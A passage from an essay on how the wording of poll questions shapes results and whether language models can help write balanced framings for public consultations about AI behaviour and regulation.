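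A pollster needs a long run of proposals with nothing new before stopping. If one proposal in 20 would still bring up something new, there is a 60 percent chance that ten in a row will not, so a pollster who stops after ten will often stop too early. It takes 59 in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent. Saturation also depends on where one looks. Someone who reads only one newspaper will soon stop finding new framings, but may have missed those used elsewhere.

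The rule must not depend on the poll's results. Suppose a pollster tests wordings from the list of ten one at a time, and the first four give 47, 58, 40 and 45 percent for the permit. The running average is 47 percent, then 52.5, 48.3 and 47.5. A pollster who wants a majority for the permit can stop after the second wording and say two are enough.

Saturation shows how many considerations there are, but the pollster may not be able to afford a framing for each. If 40 proposals qualify and the budget allows for eight, the pollster can sort them by the consideration they mention, publish the groups, and draw from each at random. The random draw doesn't make the groups neutral, but it stops anyone from choosing the wording within a group that best suits their purposes.

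### What happens when one frame is left out?

After the poll, the pollster can show how much the result depends on each framing by recalculating it with that framing left out. Suppose the draw produced five of the ten wordings, with 45, 47, 49, 52 and 61 percent for the permit:

| Wording left out | Average support for the permit |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| The one with 45% | 52.3% |
| The one with 47% | 51.8% |
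| The one with 49% | 51.3% |
| The one with 52% | 50.5% |
| The one with 61% | 48.3% |

The averages show a majority for a permit only if the last wording is included. That wording may still be fair, but readers should look at it closely before accepting the result. If each wording had 400 respondents, these averages would have margins of error of more than 2 points, so the poll would not establish a majority even with the last wording.

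The same table helps with other methods. If a rule requires a majority under every framing and returns no verdict, leaving out each framing in turn shows whether a single framing prevented a verdict.

This check can fail when the set contains near-copies of a framing. If the set contained two versions of the 61 percent wording, the average would be 52.5 percent, and removing either version would leave it at 50.8 percent, still a majority. The pollster should therefore also recalculate the average with each group of similar framings left out.

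Leaving framings out cannot reveal what was never in the set, but a simple calculation helps. If *k* framings have an average of *m* percent, one more framing will remove the majority if its support is below

50(*k* + 1) − *km*

In the example this is 300 − 254, or 46 percent. Of the five wordings that the draw left out, either the one with 40 percent or the one with 43 percent would have been enough. If this figure is published, opponents can see what result they would need to find, and everyone else can see how fragile the majority is.

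### Does somebody always have the last word?

Each of these procedures moves the designer's choice to another step, because somebody still has to define the categories, recruit the teams, recognise the sides, list the features or brief the panel. If another body supervises that person, somebody has to appoint the body. If a language model writes the framings, somebody has to write its instructions. No procedure provides the principled choice of framing that Bartels asked for.

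But people can accept a result without thinking the process was perfectly neutral. Survation polled the public just after the Electoral Commission recommended changing the UK's EU referendum question. What UK Thinks' *What do you think of the new wording from the Electoral Commission* (2015) reports that 40 percent approved of the new wording, 12 percent disapproved and 44 percent did neither. Approval was far from unanimous, but the low disapproval suggests that most people didn't think the question was rigged.

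Part of the reason may be that the British system makes wording easy to challenge. The Commission, rather than the government that proposes the question, assesses the wording and publishes its reasons, and campaigners can object. Under the UK Parliament's *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000*, ministers who set a referendum question by order must also put the Commission's views on its intelligibility before both Houses. Parliament can still ignore the advice, but the advice is on the public record.

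A pollster could offer similar protection by publishing every proposed framing, with the reason for each rejection. Anyone whose framing was rejected could ask for it to be tested on a small extra sample, outside the official result. In the five-wording example, if a rejected framing got 55 percent, the permit would still have had a majority with it included, so no one would need to settle whether rejecting it was right. If it got 35 percent, the dispute would matter, and readers would know that the majority depended on the rejection. With 300 respondents, such a test has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to tell these two cases apart.

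The argument over who should write the framings can therefore stop once the remaining disagreements no longer change the result. Sometimes two defensible sets of framings will give opposite majorities, and a pollster who finds this should publish both results without claiming that either is the majority view.

A right to challenge the framings also gives the most help to people who know about it and have time to use it. The marchers and the police will read the list of framings, but the shopkeepers may not hear of it until the day of the rally. A pollster who wants the framings to include the shopkeepers' considerations will have to go and ask them.

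## Can language models write the framings for public input on AI?

A language model can draft a hundred versions of a question in minutes, including versions that a marcher, a police officer or a shopkeeper might have written. This makes it tempting to build a frame set with one, especially for questions about AI, because the companies that make the models also ask people how those models should behave. They ask members of the public as well as paid raters, whose answers are used directly in training.

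### Do raters' scores reflect preferences?

Developers use raters' scores to train a model towards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these scores do not reflect preferences at all. They sort raters' responses into four types, illustrated here with scores that one person gave to the same answer on different occasions:

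| Type | Example (scores out of 100) | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the score with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen the raters |
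| Genuine preference | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use it for training |

The first type fits Converse's view of survey answers, and the second is close to Zaller and Feldman's. A switcher would usually count as having a constructed preference. The sorting depends on the researchers' judgment about whether anyone could care about a given reply. They also sorted only 44 cases, all chosen because the scores differed, so the results don't show how common each type is among ordinary ratings. Consistency tests also can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "sympathetic" when others take it to mean "informative".

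Their evidence on wording comes from three pairs of requests that one researcher judged to be equivalent. About a hundred raters scored how harmful each request was, and 16.7 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average harm scores of 80 and 65. For the two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only one point because raters' scores changed in opposite directions, so comparing averages would have missed these changes.

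The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated panels of five raters. The appendix reports 17 requests that flip when the panels include only the more consistent raters, but it does not explain how the 18.6 percent was calculated.

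The filter also doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. It treats raters as inconsistent if their scores vary a lot across different requests on the same theme, compared with their scores overall. A rater who gives every request about animal cruelty a 95 would pass, while one who gives a mild request 30 and a brutal one 95 might fail, despite perhaps reading more carefully. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter.

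Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who scored two pairs of reworded requests. The average shift was 17.7 points, and only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. They report that about 13 percent of participants, which would be two people, moved by 15 points or more on either pair. It is hard to see how two people could produce so large an average.

One objection is that a richer statistical model could absorb the inconsistency as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency leans towards leniency, so it isn't ordinary noise, but this reply depends on how well their filter works. Another objection is that the raters were simply inattentive. They reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. Cost seems a minor problem, since they estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede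 that no one yet knows whether filtering raters improves the trained model.

They found that age, income, education and politics hardly predicted which raters were inconsistent, so leaving out switchers would not obviously silence the poor or the badly educated, though it would remove lenient raters. This is a good reason to vary the wording that raters see, but it doesn't justify discarding the answers of people who switch.

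### What do polls on AI regulation show?

The public's answers about AI also seem to depend on how the question is asked, though most of the evidence is weak. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much AI should be regulated, and 48 percent said "much more" and 27 percent "somewhat more". Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a survey in which 58 percent agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. A politician could therefore cite 48, 58 or 75 percent as support for regulation. But the polls had different samples and dates, and a person can consistently want somewhat more regulation without wanting it to be strict.

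Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans were almost evenly split. Pew asked whether people were more concerned or excited, and five times as many said concerned as said excited. These are different questions too, because someone may find a chatbot useful at work and still worry about where the technology is going.

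Support for some regulation seems more stable than support for any particular amount. Opponents of strict rules often say that such rules would let China overtake the United States. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), 1,741 registered voters considered that trade-off and still preferred regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and that support for binding standards holds "across framing". The institute campaigns on the issue, so it would be better to test a wording from the other side as well.

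None of these comparisons assigned the wordings at random. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came close in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, where they showed 2,142 Americans messages that presented AI's environmental impact as either positive or negative. The positive messages lowered support for regulation. The messages gave people something new to think about, so the result is evidence about the effect of emphasis but only weak evidence about the effect of equivalent wordings.

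A briefing can have the same effect. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) tells respondents in a questionnaire that some AI programs have broken regulations without being told to, given incorrect information and treated groups unfairly. These statements may all be true and relevant, but so could a list of AI's successes. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a sampling error of 3 points for its poll and notes that wording and order can also influence results, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

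### How have public-input exercises chosen their questions?

AI developers and their partners have run several exercises that go beyond polls. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, had about 1,000 Americans vote on short statements of how a chatbot should behave. Participants could also add their own statements, which gave them some influence over the framing.

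OpenAI kept more control over the questions in its 2025 exercise. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests that a user might make of a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then used one of its models to rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Where they disagreed with it, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others.

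OpenAI chose the requests in advance and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset from the exercise, describes the requests as synthetic and based on realistic situations in which principles of the Model Spec might be matters of opinion. A model listed different views of the ideal answer and then wrote answers to match them. The answers were varied on purpose, but neither OpenAI's account nor *CoVal* describes rewording a request to see whether the rankings changed.

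Participants could also write criteria for a good answer. For a question about universal basic income, one person wanted evidence from real trials, and another wanted the answer to treat reduced incentives to work as a serious possibility. These criteria are close to the considerations a pollster would want in a frame set. But no other participant saw them, so only the person who wrote each one rated it.

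The Collective Intelligence Project's newer *Global Dialogues* are regular international discussions. Project staff say that one round had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries. Some questions stay the same so that answers can be compared over time, some describe specific scenarios, and some come from partners, including AI companies, governments and civil society groups. Several organisations therefore contribute questions, but each partner brings its own question rather than its own wording of a shared one.

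### A pipeline with one example

A language model could fill this gap if people checked its work. The process might run as follows:

1. Write down exactly what the developer would do after a yes and after a no. Give this to the model along with the answer options, and ask for wordings that raise different considerations.
2. Show each wording to people who haven't answered the question, and ask whether the developer would do the same thing under it as under a plain version. Drop wordings that too many people say no to.
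3. Remove near-copies, or let them share weight.
4. Give each respondent one of the remaining wordings at random.
5. Publish the result for every wording, followed by any average.

Suppose a company wants to know whether it should report a user to the police when that user tells its chatbot about a plan to seriously injure someone. The four variants here are illustrative, and the figures are invented:

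| Variant | Wording | People who say it asks for the same action as A | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | If a user tells a chatbot that they plan to seriously injure someone, should the company report it to the police? | – | 58% |
| B | People tell chatbots things in confidence. If a user says they plan to seriously injure someone, should the company report it to the police? | 90% | 45% |
| C | Users expect their chats to stay private. If a user says they plan to seriously injure someone, should the company report it to the police? | 88% | 43% |
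| D | Should companies monitor chatbot conversations and report plans to seriously injure someone to the police? | 41% | Not asked |

Variant D fails the check because it adds monitoring, and someone might oppose monitoring but still want the company to act on a threat it already knows about. If 500 people answer each of the other three variants, the unweighted average in favour of calling the police is 49 percent. B and C are nearly identical, and counting them as one framing raises the average to 51 percent. Both averages are within the margin of error of 50 percent. The company should report that a majority favours calling the police when the question is plain, that a majority opposes it when the question mentions privacy, and that the poll does not establish an overall majority.

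So far, the process has caught a change of meaning and a near-copy, but it missed that no wording was about the person who might get hurt.

### What happens when people answer questions that a model wrote?

The closest test of model-written rewordings is *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 write value questions on subjects such as euthanasia, along with several paraphrases of each. They reviewed 657 English questions on controversial topics and removed only three paraphrases for changing the meaning. One of these had changed a question about whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship into one about its "responsibility" to do so. For other languages, they asked annotators whether sets of paraphrases were "asking the same thing". The annotators said yes more often than chance would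 predict, which is a weak standard.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a company-funded study, applied a stricter check to the same material. It excluded 19 of 108 pairs because a fixed list of rules flagged wording that might make a question broader or stronger, for instance by changing "citizens" to "everyone" or "should" to "necessary". So the share of paraphrases that change the meaning could be under 1 percent or nearly 18 percent, depending on who checks and how. A pollster interested in framing needs the stricter check, because changing "should" to "necessary" could easily change some answers.

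Moore and colleagues also had 81 people answer a question in all its versions. Chidichimo and colleagues found that people's answers agreed across these paraphrases about 85 percent of the time. Rewording may not explain all of the other 15 percent, because people also change their answers when the same question is repeated word for word. In a separate personality survey that Chidichimo and colleagues analysed, people gave the same answer to an identical item only about 73 percent of the time, though those items had more answer options, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Without an identical repeat of the value questions, nobody can tell how much of the 15 percent is due to wording.

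A medical study looks more encouraging at first. *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent* (Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2023) used language models to write 178 variants of eight questions about depression. A psychologist screened them and kept 67. People answered every day for two weeks, and the variants measured depression about as reliably as the original questionnaire.

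The surviving variants would not work in a poll, though. One variant of a question about feeling worthless asked about being a burden to others, and one variant of a question about feeling depressed asked about changes in sleep. These are sensible ways to detect depression, and a total over eight questions can tolerate some change in what each one asks. A poll on whether a company should call the police reports the answer to a single question, so any change in what it asks directly affects the result.

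People seem to like the way models write. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people in South Africa about climate questions that GPT-4o had adapted from an American survey. The participants found the adapted versions slightly clearer and less biased. But a question can seem unbiased and still change people's answers, as the wording "not allow" does.

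The same study has an example of the danger. The researchers had a model review the statement that Congress acts in the best interests of American citizens. The model suggested saying that Congress "consistently prioritizes" those interests "over political agendas". The new wording may be more specific, but it is also much harder to agree with.

Most of these studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes. They still make some when they lack context. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol received only the incomplete opening of a survey question, without the answer options. It misinterpreted the question and wrote five versions that the original options did not fit. The researchers now include the options in their instructions and have a model check that the options still fit each new version. That check would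 not catch the problem with variant D, because "yes" and "no" still fit it.

### Can models stand in for the respondents too?

Models are poor guides to which wordings matter, though having them answer the questions would be cheaper still. When Chidichimo and colleagues gave GPT-4's paraphrases to nine models, eight gave the same answer every time, while the people in the same comparison gave different answers 15 percent of the time. A company that tested its wordings on models might wrongly conclude that wording makes no difference.

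Models can also react more strongly than people do. Reversing the answer options in an American election survey lowered the share of people choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The same change lowered it by 10.6 points for one model and had no effect on another. A Finnish experiment varied who was said to be making an argument, and the average effect on people was about half a point on a ten-point scale. Claude's predictions of these effects were off by an average of 1.1 points, more than twice the size of the effects.

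*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated respondents respond in systematically different ways to instructions with the same meaning. This matters to people who study models, but it isn't evidence of how framing affects the public, which is what a pollster needs to know.

### A hundred framings may be worth three

The best statistical argument for using a model is that frame error shrinks only when a poll uses more framings. With the 10-point spread between framings assumed earlier, going from four independent framings to a hundred would cut the standard error from 5 points to 1. Having people write a hundred framings would be impractical for most pollsters. Yun and colleagues cite a study of motivational messages in which GPT-4 took 6 seconds to write one and people took 73 seconds on average.

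But a hundred framings from one model are not independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for near-copies gives

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 3.3

so they carry about as much information as three independent framings. The standard error is then 5.5 points, slightly worse than with four framings from unconnected writers. Writing a thousand would hardly help, because with this correlation the total can never exceed 3.3 by much. The 0.3 is an assumption, and a pollster would have to estimate the real figure from people's answers.

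There are reasons to expect some correlation. Adhikari and colleagues cite two studies that found model-written survey questions too broad or generic. The evidence on political slant is mostly indirect. Moore and colleagues cite research in which models' own answers to social surveys leaned left or matched the values of people in places like Silicon Valley. A model with those leanings might still write balanced questions when asked to, but it might also put one side's case better than the other's.

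Models can still help with unusual viewpoints. A pollster can ask for wordings that would appeal to a prison officer, a domestic violence charity or someone who has been falsely accused, and get a plausible draft of each. A panel of 25 citizens might not include anyone with these viewpoints. The drafts are guesses at what such people would say, so they are more useful for deciding whom to consult than as a substitute for consulting them.

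Checking the drafts now takes more work than writing them. Having 50 people compare each of a hundred wordings with a plain version requires 5,000 judgments. Even then, a result of 80 percent for any one wording has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the pollster would need more checkers for wordings near the cut-off.

### When the developer's own model asks about the developer

OpenAI controlled many of the steps in its exercise. It picked the requests, one of its models wrote the answers, another interpreted the rules, and its staff decided which changes to adopt. The 80 percent agreement depends on all the earlier steps, and OpenAI says that results can change with the interpreting model. OpenAI also listed these limits and published the data, which lets outsiders look for problems. Still, participants could only disagree with the company about situations it had thought to include.

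The conflict of interest is greater when acting on the public's answer would cost the developer money. Reporting users to the police takes staff and may drive customers away. Two of the three wordings that survived in the example stress privacy, which would suit a company that prefers not to report, even if nobody intended this. But the company might just as easily fear blame after an attack and want a mandate to report, so an outsider can't tell which way the bias would run just from knowing that the company has an interest.

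Polling firms face a milder version of the problem. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes a survey about AI that Gallup is running in more than 140 countries in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Lau and Nugroho point out that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another, so someone has to make many choices about wording. The partnership is not evidence that Microsoft influenced those choices, but readers will want to know who made them.

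An experiment could test whether models favour their makers. Models from three developers could each follow identical instructions to write a hundred framings of the same questions about all three companies. If people gave more favourable answers about a company when its own model had written the framing, the model would be helping its maker. A difference of about 5 points should be detectable with 1,000 respondents answering each model's framings of a question, if the standard deviation between framings is 10 points.

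### Which remedies help?

Using several models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose five models write 20 framings each, with a correlation of 0.3 between framings from the same model and 0.1 between framings from different models. Together, the 100 framings provide as much information as about seven independent ones, roughly twice as much as 100 framings from a single model. The gain could be much smaller if all the models learned the same slant from similar text. For questions about a particular developer, the simplest precaution is to leave out that developer's model.

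Publishing the instructions given to the model takes little effort, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* does it. Others can then rerun them and see whether they get similar wordings. But a model gives different output each time, so someone could run unbiased instructions 20 times and keep the batch that suits them best. The pollster should choose the model, the instructions and the number of runs in advance, and publish all the output.

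Another approach is to reword questions by machine translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) translates them into German and back, partly to limit the researchers' discretion over wording. This would work for checking whether small changes of wording matter. It can't add a consideration that the original question leaves out, such as the victim, because translation is meant to preserve the question's meaning.

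People can supply the ideas for framings, and a model can word them. In *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys*, Velez (2024) had respondents describe issues in their own words and used a model to turn their answers into survey items while the survey was still running. The model filtered out near-copies, and later respondents rated the items. Among 820 Americans asked about important issues, this method produced highly rated topics that standard lists would probably omit, such as access to mental health care and privacy protections.

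Velez's method shows the highest-rated items more often, which makes sense for finding important issues but would favor popular framings over others. To supply framings, it would need to draw items with equal probability, as Velez suggests for researchers who want the full range. Respondents in the study also rated their own issue after the model had rewritten it. A pollster could ask respondents at that point whether the rewrite kept their meaning.

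Suppose one respondent in the police example proposes this framing: "A warning could save the victim's life. If a user says they plan to seriously injure someone, should the company report it to the police?" It passes the check, and 66 percent of another 500 people say yes. With B and C still sharing weight, the new framing raises the average from 51 to 56 percent, a clear majority. Sharing weight between the near-copies had moved the average by only about 2 points. A pollster with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on finding people with something different to say than on refining the model's drafts.
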